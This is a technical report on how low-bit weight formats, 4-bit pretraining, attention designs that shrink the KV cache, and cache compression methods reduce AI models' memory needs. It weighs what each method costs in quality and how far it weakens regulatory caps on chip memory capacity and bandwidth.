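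### Rounding a finished model, or training it to be rounded

The older approach, post-training quantization, rounds the weights of a finished model. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) describe its two standard methods in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. GPTQ (2022) works layer by layer and corrects for the rounding using an estimate of how the error curves around each weight. AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the channels of weights that matter most, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Neither method retrains the model, so anyone who has the weights can apply them with little compute.

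Quantization-aware training trains a model to work with rounded weights. The program keeps a high-precision master copy of each weight and rounds it to 4 bits before every forward pass, so the loss reflects the rounded model. A tiny change in a master weight usually doesn't change the rounded weight, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program therefore ignores the rounding step in the backward pass and applies the gradient directly to the master weight. Over many steps, the master weights move to values that still work well after rounding.

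DeepSeek trained the expert weights of *DeepSeek-V4* this way, in MXFP4, during the stage after pretraining. Its program rounds the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, then converts them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. The second conversion loses nothing because the 8-bit format has a wide enough range to absorb the block scales. It also let the engineers reuse their existing 8-bit training software. When the model generates its attempts in reinforcement learning, it runs on the actual 4-bit weights. That saves memory and reduces memory reads in decode, the part of training where offloading helps least. DeepSeek's account of the method doesn't compare the result with the same model at higher precision, so it is evidence that a company was willing to ship such weights but provides little evidence of how much they reduce quality.

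### What released models lose at 4 bits

The test of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, comes closest to isolating the effect of low-bit weights. Its developers made three NVFP4 versions that shared the same 4-bit weights and differed only in the precision of their activations. The average score over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, fell by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations. The loss therefore came from rounding the activations, which speeds up arithmetic, while rounding the weights, which saves memory, caused no measurable loss. However, the measurement is coarse, because the 0.75-point gain is as big as the loss and is presumably noise, since rounding discards information.

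The developers released the version with 4-bit activations because of its speed. Across seven benchmarks, the 375-billion-weight model in this version scored 0.6 points below its 16-bit original, and the 32-billion-weight model scored 1.1 points below its own.

Other developers had more trouble. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "non-negligible quality drop" from rounding a finished model to NVFP4, even with some layers left at 8 bits. The developers fixed it with quantization-aware distillation, which trains the rounded model to reproduce the original's outputs on a fixed set of texts. They also used AWQ to make a 4-bit integer version, with 30 layers at 4 bits and the last 10 at 8 bits. If the layers are equally large, the weights average 5 bits before counting scales, so they take up at best 3.2 times less memory than 16-bit weights.

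For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia produced candidates by plain rounding and by distillation, then picked the one that best preserved both the original model's accuracy and the length of its answers.

Low-bit weights therefore cut the memory needed for weights by a factor of roughly 3 to 3.8, a one-off saving for a developer under a memory cap. The baseline for a cap written in late 2026 already includes much of this saving, because developers routinely publish 4-bit versions of their models. The minimum number of bits a weight needs is a separate, theoretical question.

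### Pretraining in 4 bits

Developers can also do most of the arithmetic of pretraining in 4 bits. Nvidia's 2025 study trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and trained the same model in 8 bits for comparison. For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss on unseen text was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's. The gap widened to slightly over 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (the size of the training steps) came down. Benchmark scores moved in both directions:

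| Benchmark group | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Maths | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Nvidia suspects that noise explains the drop in coding performance. If so, gains and losses of two or three points mean little anywhere in the table. Nvidia ran both models in 16-bit arithmetic for these tests, so the scores don't include any further loss from running a model at 4 bits.

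The run needed several safeguards. The engineers kept 16% of the linear layers, most of them at the end of the network, in 16 bits. They rounded gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so the errors average out. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times in five and 3 otherwise. They also mixed the values in each group of 16 with a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that spreads an outlier over its neighbours. Finally, they used the same rounded weights in the forward and backward passes. Training got worse when they removed any one of these safeguards, and it diverged when they put every linear layer in 4 bits.

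*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* also measures how much extra training it takes to close a loss gap. An 8-billion-weight model finished with a loss 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in 16-bit training, and 2.5% higher in MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more training tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. A gap of one percentage point can therefore take much more training to close, even if it barely affects benchmark scores.

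Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, narrowed the gap with a recipe that combines several groups' methods. After a trillion tokens, their 8-billion-weight model finished less than 1.2% behind 16-bit training, and a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model less than 0.81% behind. The high-precision layers were still necessary. When the researchers quantized every layer of the 8-billion-weight model, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, which sells the chips built for NVFP4.

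Short runs can make 4-bit training look safer than it is. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-weight Llama model was trained on 160 billion tokens with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software. Its final loss was 1.34% higher than that of the same model trained in 16 bits, or 0.87% higher when the last four blocks were kept in 16 bits. The evidence from Agrusa and colleagues suggests that a run of that length ends before the failure would appear. The training recipe also made a large difference in the same experiment. With MXFP4, the gap was 6.53% without a Hadamard transform and 2.11% with one. Each figure compares losses on a single final batch, so small differences between versions mean little.

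Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to pretrain much bigger models, including the 120-billion-weight *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the 550-billion-weight *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Their release shows that the method is stable at that size. To measure any loss of accuracy, someone would have to train the same model again at higher precision.

### Why 4-bit training saves little memory

"4-bit training" refers to the precision of the numbers that go into the matrix multiplications. Nvidia's recipe keeps the master weights, the gradients and both of Adam's running averages in 32 bits.

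NVFP4 therefore shrinks only the two-byte working copy of each weight, to about 0.56 bytes, and leaves the other 14 of the standard 16 bytes unchanged. In the 70-billion-weight example, this cuts the training state by 9%, from 1,120 GB to about 1,019 GB, or by less if some layers stay in 16 bits. Nvidia's 32-bit gradients take two more bytes per weight than the standard recipe's, which adds 140 GB and more than cancels the saving. A program can save more on activations by keeping the inputs of the multiplications in 4 bits until the backward pass, but attention and several other parts of the model stay at their original precision.

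Developers gain mainly speed from 4-bit training. Nvidia's GB200 chips do matrix arithmetic four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, and its GB300 chips do it six times as fast. A chip's TPP, the US rating of processing power, stays the same if the chip does four times as many operations on numbers a quarter as long. When matrix multiplications take up most of the training time, 4-bit pretraining can therefore weaken a compute cap set in TPP by a factor of up to about four, but it weakens a cap on training memory by at most a tenth.

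### Whether heavily trained models resist rounding

In 2024, two studies suggested that quantization would stop working as developers trained on more text. Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), fitted a formula of this form:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E + δ

*N* is the model's effective number of weights, which is lower if training used low precision. *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, *E*, *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The last term, *δ*, is the extra loss from rounding the finished model. Training on more tokens makes the second term smaller, but Kumar and colleagues found that it also makes *δ* larger. Past some point, *δ* grows faster than the second term falls, so further training makes the rounded model worse.

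One intuitive explanation is that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Using saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of models, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that the extra loss from rounding rises with D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times the text means about 3.4 times the extra loss. If that held at the frontier, memory caps would weaken more slowly than the 4-bit formats suggest, because the most capable models would be the hardest to compress. But the checkpoints went up to only about 206 billion tokens, and the paper projects to 100 trillion, nearly 500 times as many.

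*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes the apparent effect of training data in the earlier experiments mostly to their learning-rate settings. The study tracked the error from 3-bit rounding during the training of OLMo2 and other open models. The error jumped when the learning rate fell near the end of training, regardless of how much text the model had seen. Nvidia's 2025 study and Agrusa and colleagues also saw the gap widen in 4-bit pretraining when the learning rate came down, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the damage depends on a learning-rate schedule that developers can adjust.

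The amount of text may still matter somewhat. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that even when a model trains with 4-bit weights and activations, the error rises with the number of tokens, though it falls as the model gets larger. The tests covered models of up to 973 million weights and up to 200 billion tokens. Newer work has added many training runs, but not on much larger models. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) draws on 375 new runs, covering every pairing of three forward and five backward rounding schemes. One of its extrapolation tests uses an older set of runs to predict results for models of 200 million weights from those of 30 to 100 million.

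Released models are better evidence than such small models of whether heavily trained models can be released with 4-bit weights, which is what matters for a memory cap. Nvidia prepared 25 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Super and published the model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens before moving the expert weights to 4 bits. Heavy training evidently doesn't prevent a model from being released at 4 bits. It may increase the need for extra training to tolerate rounding, which takes computation but doesn't reduce the memory saving.

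### Long problems

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and each rounded calculation feeds into the next. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model withstood rounding better than those trained by reinforcement learning. Mild quantization didn't lengthen the models' working, but aggressive quantization could, especially in small models.

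Lotfi and colleagues examined this lengthening in five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. With 4-bit weights, their smallest model mostly kept its accuracy. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, harsher settings did this to it:

| Version | Correct | Average tokens of working |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |
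| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 |

Many of the new errors occurred because the model reached the right solution and then abandoned it. This happened in 139 of the 3-bit AWQ version's 265 wrong answers, compared with 19 of 72 at 16 bits. Rounding changed the model's predictions most where the next word was already uncertain, and made the model more likely to write words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that start a new line of reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues shortened the working by 12–23% on average by making such words less likely, with little or no loss of accuracy. Bigger models also lost less accuracy from rounding. At 14 billion weights, 3-bit AWQ lowered accuracy by 4 points on average.

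Longer answers reduce the memory saving. Three-bit weights take up 3/16 as much space as 16-bit ones, but with 4.5 times as many tokens, the chip still reads 84% as many bytes of weights per answer. The KV cache also grows. In the 70-billion-weight example, going from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens would raise each user's cache from 1.7 GB to 7.7 GB. Nvidia's check on answer length is useful because accuracy scores don't measure these effects.

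Most published tests are much shorter than the work people now give to AI agents, and small losses can compound. Suppose rounding lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.8%. On tasks of ten steps, success falls from 99% to 98%, about the size of loss that K2-Horizon's developers measured. On tasks of a thousand steps, it falls from 37% to 14%. (This assumes that one error ruins the task. Models that notice and repair their mistakes would lose less.)

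The loss of a rare skill is just as easy to miss. If rounding destroyed an ability that one question in a thousand requires, the average score would drop by a tenth of a percentage point, which is well within the noise.

Scoring methods can further hide such losses. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) tested a 397-billion-weight model in NVFP4 on 15,461 questions, but cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and weighted each benchmark by its number of questions, which gave small, hard benchmarks little influence. Nvidia's accuracy measure for Nemotron 3.5 is the median over benchmarks, which would barely change if the score on one benchmark collapsed. The K2-Horizon developers allowed up to 65,536 tokens and still warned that their benchmarks don't establish accuracy at the longest inputs the models accept.

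Some researchers have begun to test long tasks directly. *QUASAR* (2026) measured how well NVFP4 models retrieve details from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and how often their long answers finish within 32,000 tokens. Its training method scored best on ordinary benchmarks and also did better than rival 4-bit versions on these long tasks, so part of the loss depends on how developers quantize.

*Mix-Quant* (2026) found that running a model in NVFP4 throughout can substantially harm agents that work with long inputs. Using NVFP4 only for prefill and higher precision for decode recovered much of the loss. This speeds up reading long inputs, but the chip then needs the higher-precision weights in memory to write the answer, so it loses the memory saving that would have weakened a memory cap.

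## Attention designs that need a smaller KV cache, and their ablations

Low-bit formats shrink the KV cache by making each stored number smaller. Developers can also shrink it by designing a model to store fewer numbers for each token it has read. Such designs have cut the cache by far more than a factor of four, but developers usually have to train them into the model, and the evidence on how much they reduce quality is patchy. The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers change one part of a model and keep the rest the same. Ablations are expensive to run on large models, so much of the evidence comes from comparing whole models that differ in many ways.

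### Keys, values and shared heads

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and outputs the weighted average of the values. A layer does this in many attention heads at once, each with its own queries. Later tokens need the old keys and values again but never the old queries, so each token adds this much to the cache:

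bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. The 70-billion-weight example has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which gives the figure of 327,680 bytes per token used so far.

The model in the example already saves memory through grouped-query attention, in which every eight query heads share one key-value head. A model of this width would typically have 64 query heads. If each had its own keys and values, a token would take 2.6 MB, and a 100,000-token document would take 262 GB instead of 33 GB. Multi-query attention, an older design, has a single key-value head per layer and would need only 41 KB per token.

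Multi-query attention can make a model noticeably worse, so Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention in 2023. They found that it came close to the quality of separate key-value heads while running almost as fast as multi-query attention. DeepSeek's 2024 tests on 7-billion-weight models were less favourable to grouped heads, which did worse than separate heads but better than a single shared head. Developers adopted grouped heads anyway, and *DeepSeek-V4* treats eight key-value heads of dimension 128 as a common configuration. The baseline for a memory cap set today therefore already includes this saving.

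### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024. The layer stores one short list of numbers per token, called a latent vector, instead of sharing keys and values between heads. It can reconstruct every head's keys and values from this vector.

1. The layer multiplies the token's internal representation *h* by a matrix *D*, the down-projection, to get a latent vector *c* = *D h* of 512 numbers. It stores *c*.
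2. Each head has two up-projection matrices, *K* and *V*. The head's key would be *K c* and its value *V c*.
3. To score an earlier token, the head needs the product of its query *q* with that token's key. But *q* · (*K c*) equals (*K*ᵀ*q*) · *c*, so the program can multiply the query by *K*ᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent vector.
4. The output is a weighted average of the values *V c*. This equals *V* times the weighted average of the latent vectors, so the program averages first and multiplies by *V* once at the end.

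The program absorbs the up-projections into the query and the output, so it never has to build or store full keys and values for the earlier text.

Word order complicates this because most models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on the position. In step 3, that rotation would come between the query and *K* and differ for every earlier token, so the program would have to prepare the query separately for each one. DeepSeek instead leaves the latent part unrotated and stores a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, that encodes position. The score is the sum of the two parts' contributions.

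DeepSeek-V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 70 KB per token. With 128 separate heads of dimension 128, the same model would need 2 × 61 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 4.0 MB, which is 57 times as much. With eight grouped heads, it would need only 3.6 times as much. Software that expands the latent vectors into full keys and values loses the saving, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in his notes on cache sizes.

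Latent attention takes more arithmetic during decode than attention with ready-made keys and values. For each earlier token, a head does 1,088 multiplications (576 for the score and 512 for the average) instead of 320 (128 + 64 for the key and 128 for the value). Since the processor is mostly idle during decode, the extra arithmetic adds little time.

In 2024 DeepSeek also trained mixture-of-experts models with latent attention and with separate heads, and the latent versions scored higher on most benchmarks. However, DeepSeek was testing its own invention, and the benchmarks were mostly short. Adoption by other developers is further evidence, because they had strong reason to check that the design worked. According to Raschka, GLM-5, Mistral Large 4 and LongCat-2.5 all store latent caches of this kind.

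### Sparse attention reads less but stores slightly more

In ordinary attention, the chip reads the whole cache for every new token. Sparse attention adds a small indexer that scores all the earlier tokens with little compute and picks the ones to read in full. Any token might be picked for a later query, so the model still has to store all of them, plus a short key for each token that the indexer uses.

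DeepSeek-V3.2 added such an indexer to V3's design, with a key of 128 numbers per token in each layer. Raschka calculates that this raises the cache from 70,272 to 85,888 bytes per token at 16 bits. (DeepSeek's own software stores the indexer's keys in fewer bits, so the real increase is smaller.) Suppose the indexer picks 2,048 tokens, the number in several current models, from a 100,000-token document:

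| | Stored | Read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Without an indexer | 7.0 GB | 7.0 GB |
| With an indexer | 8.6 GB | 1.7 GB |

Sparse attention reduces bandwidth needs to about a quarter but raises capacity needs by 22%. It therefore weakens limits on a chip's memory bandwidth, such as the January 2026 US rule, but not limits on memory capacity.

The indexer's own keys take up most of the remaining 1.7 GB, so developers have started to store fewer of them. GLM-5 has an indexer in each of its 78 layers. GLM-5.2 has only 21 indexers, and the other layers reuse their selections. This cuts the extra storage from 22% to 6%.

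### Merging the entries of neighbouring tokens

The attention layers of *DeepSeek-V4* store one cache entry for several tokens. Nearly all of them alternate between two types.

Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. For each token, the layer computes a candidate entry of 512 numbers and a weight for each number, and the stored entry is a weighted average of the candidates. Each average covers its four tokens and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. For each new token, an indexer then picks 1,024 entries in the larger V4 model, or 512 in the smaller one.

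Heavily compressed attention makes one entry for every 128 tokens, without overlap or an indexer. A million-token text has only about 7,800 entries, few enough for the chip to read them all.

In both types, one entry serves as key and value for every head. A token's own block may be unfinished, so the token can't attend to it through the merged entries. Each layer therefore also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

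The larger V4 model has 30 layers of the first type and 31 of the second. An entry in the first type comes with an indexer key of 128 numbers, for 640 in total. At 16 bits, Raschka's calculation is

(30 × 640 ÷ 4 + 31 × 512 ÷ 128) × 2 bytes = 9,848 bytes per token

and all but 248 of those bytes come from the first type. DeepSeek stores most of the numbers in 8 bits, which nearly halves the total. At a million tokens, the company puts the cache at 10% of V3.2's for the larger model and 7% for the smaller.

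The saving is proportionally smaller for short conversations. The uncompressed last 128 tokens take about 8 MB per user at 16 bits, however long the text is. That is negligible next to the 9.8 GB for a million tokens, but it adds about a quarter to the 30 MB for a 3,000-token chat.

DeepSeek's main evidence on quality compares whole models. Before post-training, the smaller V4 model scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of questions about long documents, while V3.2, which has more than twice as many weights, scored 40.2. DeepSeek also changed the training data, the optimizer and the connections between layers, so the scores don't isolate how merging tokens affects quality. But they show that a model with 7% of V3.2's cache can do better on long documents, which would matter more to a regulator than the cause. On another test, which asks the model to retrieve details from a long conversation,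 accuracy began to drop visibly beyond 128,000 tokens, though DeepSeek considers it still strong at a million.

### Sharing one cache between layers

V4.1-Flash, the successor to the smaller V4 model, has 40 layers, but only four of them add to the growing cache. DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1-Flash gives the layout:

- The first two layers attend only to the last 128 tokens.
- The next 18 layers form three groups of six. The first layer in each group stores one entry for every two tokens, and the other five reuse those entries.
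- The last 20 layers all share a single cache with one entry per token.

That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. Every layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own window of recent tokens. Most layers that reuse an earlier layer's cache also reuse that layer's selection of entries, but four of the last 20 layers make a new selection from the same cache.

DeepSeek then stores the entries in 4 bits. The 512 main numbers take 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scales (one for every 16 numbers), and the 128-number indexer key takes 68 bytes with its scales. Each entry therefore takes 356 bytes, and 2.5 entries per token gives the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports. This is about a quarter of the size of the smaller V4 model's cache. By Raschka's 16-bit figures, the new layout shrinks the cache by a factor of 2.15, and the lower precision accounts for most of the remaining reduction.

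Sharing between layers saves capacity but doesn't by itself save bandwidth, because each layer has to read the shared entries again. To limit reading, DeepSeek has the first of the last 20 layers scan the whole text and mark up to 16,384 promising positions. The four layers that make a new selection search only those positions. With DeepSeek's layer counts, a new token at the end of a million-token text requires reading about 180 MB of the 890 MB cache. For a single user, that is small next to the roughly 8.5 GB taken up by the model's 16 billion active weights at 4 bits with scales.

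The cache has also become small compared with the stored weights. The 552 billion main weights would take up 293 GB in MXFP4, as much as the caches of about 330 users with a million tokens each. A cap on memory capacity therefore limits a model like this mostly through the size of its weights. Even eliminating the cache would do little more to weaken the cap, unless the operator served hundreds of very long texts at once.

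DeepSeek describes the loss from the 4-bit cache as marginal, after training the model to tolerate it. Its engineers left the windows of recent tokens in 8 bits because those proved sensitive to rounding. The scores before post-training suggest some caution about the design as a whole:

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights, without lookup memory | 284 billion | 552 billion | 1.6 trillion |
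| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 44.7 | 45.2 | 51.5 |

V4.1-Flash overtook the much larger V4-Pro on the knowledge and coding tests shown, but it hardly improved on V4-Flash on long documents, where the cache matters most. The smaller cache may be the reason, but this is only one benchmark, and V4-Pro's size may help it more there than elsewhere. DeepSeek reports no systematic loss in its own tests, but acknowledges that the model may select the wrong entries in untested situations.

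### Sliding windows and fixed-size states

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 512, and discards older cache entries, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. Developers mix these layers with "global" layers that attend to the whole text, so that the model can still use distant tokens.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 39 sliding-window layers and 9 global ones. If every layer kept the whole text, each token would take 222,720 bytes of KV cache. The global layers account for 23,040 of those bytes, so a 100,000-token document needs about 2.3 GB for the global layers, plus a fixed 0.1 GB for the sliding-window layers if the window is 512 tokens long, instead of 22.3 GB.

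Small windows and a high share of windowed layers have hurt quality in the past, especially on long texts. This is partly because attention weights must sum to one, so a head must give its full weight to the tokens in its window even when none are relevant. A "sink" fixes this by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets the head give almost no weight to any token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that with sinks, models that mix windowed and global layers matched or beat models with only global layers.

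*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) found that scattering the global layers through the network worked better than putting them all at the start or the end. The models had about a billion weights and were trained on 60 billion tokens with 512-token windows.

Linear attention goes further and replaces the list of keys and values with a single matrix per head, called the state. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for one version, Lightning Attention:

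new state = γ × old state + value × keyᵀ

The last term is a matrix containing the product of each number in the value with each number in the key. Multiplying the state by a query gives a weighted sum of all past values. Each value's weight depends on how well its key matches the query, and is multiplied by γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every token since. Other versions, such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, use different rules for fading old values and updating the state.

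The state in linear attention does not grow with the length of the text. With a head dimension of 128, it has 128 × 128 numbers per head, so a layer with 64 heads needs 2.1 MB at 16 bits. The KV cache for one layer of the 70-billion-weight example reaches that size at 512 tokens, so linear attention would take more memory for shorter texts. For a million tokens, it would take about 1/2,000 as much.

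Squeezing a long text into a fixed state loses detail, so most developers keep some ordinary attention layers. Qwen3-Next uses ordinary attention in one of every four layers. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared its similar Kimi Linear design with a model that used latent attention in every layer, training both with the same recipe. Kimi Linear needed about a quarter of the cache for long texts and scored higher on most tests. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons of a cache-saving design, although it used a mid-sized model with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token.

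The growing part of the cache varies enormously between designs. Except in the last row, these figures assume 16-bit numbers, and they leave out windows and fixed states:

| Model | Main way of saving cache | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight example, 64 key-value heads | None | 2,621,440 | 262 GB |
| The same, 8 key-value heads | Shared heads | 327,680 | 33 GB |
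| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 70,272 | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen3-Next | Linear layers | 24,576 | 2.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Merged tokens | 9,848 | 1.0 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Shared layers | 3,200 | 0.32 GB |
| The same, as released | Shared layers, 4-bit cache | 890 | 0.09 GB |

Some new designs need more cache. Ouro-Thinking has only 2.6 billion weights, but it runs each token through its 48 layers four times and by default stores a separate cache for each pass. By Raschka's count, this takes 1.5 MiB (1.57 MB) per token, nearly five times as much as the 70-billion-weight example. Keeping only one pass's cache would cut this by three-quarters.

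### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published the most detailed account of a cache-saving design that failed. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model mixed Lightning Attention with ordinary attention and appeared to match ordinary attention on standard benchmarks, including one for long texts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that at larger scale the design showed clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information to reach an answer.

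For a later model, M2, MiniMax tried sliding windows. It continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, with different shares of windowed layers, different position settings and added sink tokens. No version reliably matched full attention, in which every layer attends to the whole text, so M2 uses full attention in all 62 layers. M2 still shares each key-value head among six query heads, so MiniMax gave up only part of the available memory saving.

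The results depended heavily on the length of the text. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, summarizes the comparison:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window mix |
|---|---|---|
| Two retrieval tasks, 32,000 tokens | 99 on both | 99 on both |
| Finding the most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |

The full-attention model also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two many-to-one translation tests. On ordinary benchmarks after fine-tuning, full attention did better on a science test and two coding tests, while the sliding-window version did better at following instructions and on two agent tests. A developer who had run only the shorter tests would have concluded that the smaller cache did not reduce performance.

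Differences in setup may explain why Xiaomi found the opposite. Xiaomi used learned sinks rather than the sink tokens that MiniMax added, and MiniMax introduced the windows through continued training. The two companies also ran different tests. The results suggest that sliding windows can work, but that a developer can't be sure they will without long-context tests at full scale.

MiniMax also had practical reasons. Software for linear and sparse attention was less mature, and some of it couldn't reuse the stored cache when many requests began with the same text, as is routine for coding agents that keep returning to one set of files. Fixed-size states can also be sensitive to low precision, so estimates of cap decay can't assume that an eightfold saving from the design and a fourfold saving from 4-bit storage multiply to a 32-fold saving.

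With M3, MiniMax moved to sparse attention, in which an initial filter picks which blocks of the cache to read. In its launch announcement, MiniMax claims that at a million tokens M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's arithmetic per token and decodes more than 15 times as fast. It also claims that sparse attention matched full attention on the "vast majority of capabilities" in several ablations. It doesn't claim a smaller cache. The company chose this design, which speeds up reading and can leave the whole text in storage, after finding that discarding or condensing old text hurt its models. For a regulator, M3 is therefore evidence that bandwidth limits are weakening, but not that capacity limits are.

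### Changing the design of an existing model

Most of the memory savings from these attention designs come with new models, because a model's attention layers work only with the kind of cache they trained on. If a developer deleted half of a finished model's key-value heads or merged every four tokens, the remaining layers would receive inputs they had never learned to use. By contrast, anyone can round a finished model's weights in a few hours.

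An existing model can be converted to a design with a smaller KV cache by training it further. The Google researchers who proposed grouped-query attention converted existing models by averaging the heads in each group and then training for about 5% of the original computation. That is still a lot of computation for a frontier model. If the same share applied to the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, 137 H200s, just enough to hold its training state, would need more than three months.

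Converting a model to windows or linear layers is harder, because the model loses direct access to earlier text. MiniMax's failed attempts used up to trillions of tokens, a noticeable fraction of the 29.2 trillion in M2's pretraining. Researchers are looking for methods that need less compute. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) is part of a line of work that trains a mixed model to imitate an existing one. It chooses which layers should keep full attention by measuring how far the two models' predictions differ.

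Developers can add some of these savings to a model that has already been pretrained. DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache and restricted search only after pretraining, but built the sharing between layers into the architecture from the start. Lower precision is therefore the easiest of these savings to add to an existing model.

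## Controlled tests of compressing an existing model's KV cache

Operators can also compress an existing model's KV cache without retraining the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can store the cache in 8 bits with a single setting. A software update can therefore save memory on chips that a regulator has already counted under a memory cap, whereas most new attention designs are available only in new models.

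Operators can compress the cache by quantization, which stores every entry in fewer bits, or by eviction, which deletes the entries that seem least useful.

### Deleting entries

Attention usually concentrates on a small part of the text, so eviction methods such as H2O and SnapKV keep the stored tokens that have received the most attention, up to a fixed limit, and delete the rest. Keeping a quarter of the tokens shrinks the cache fourfold.

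Past attention doesn't perfectly predict which tokens the model will need later. *PackKV* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may need a deleted token again, and the program must then either recompute the entry or produce a worse answer. This is likely to happen when a coding agent asks ten different questions about the same files. Sparse attention avoids the problem but doesn't save memory capacity.

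Eviction also works poorly with paged memory. Serving programs allocate cache memory in fixed blocks, often of 16 tokens, and can reuse a block only when it is empty. If a method deletes three-quarters of the tokens at scattered positions, the chance that all 16 tokens in a block are gone is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. The program then has to copy the remaining tokens into new blocks before it can reuse the memory.

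*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find one sentence hidden in documents of up to 104,000 tokens. With the cache cut to a quarter of its size, quantization methods did better than SnapKV and a similar eviction method. The researchers were testing their own quantization method, but one would expect this result because eviction deletes most entries, while quantization makes each one slightly less precise.

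### Separate scales for keys and values

Much of the later work follows KIVI and KVQuant, two methods from 2024, in quantizing keys and values differently. Some positions in the key, called channels, hold much larger numbers than others. Calver (2026), in *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention*, notes that the ranges of two channels in one head commonly differ by a factor of 100. If two such channels shared a scale, the one with the smaller range would lose nearly all its detail, as the other weights in a block do when the block contains an outlier.

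KIVI and KVQuant therefore give each key channel its own scale over a run of tokens. In values, the large numbers don't stay in particular channels, so both methods give each token's value its own scale. KVQuant also quantizes keys before the model rotates them to encode their position, because the rotation spreads the numbers out. In *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression*, Cheong, Son and Yoo (2026) found 35% less error in an 8-billion-weight Llama model when they compressed keys before the rotation.

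The survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, puts KIVI at about 2 bits per number and KVQuant, which keeps outliers at 16 bits, at 4.3. Two bits instead of 16 suggests an eightfold saving, but the program also has to store the scales. KIVI's recommended setting for keys uses groups of 64 numbers, and each group needs a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset:

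2 + (16 + 16) ÷ 64 = 2.5 bits per number

By the accounting in *PackKV*, 2-bit keys therefore take up 6.4 times less memory than 16-bit keys, and 3-bit keys 4.57 times less.

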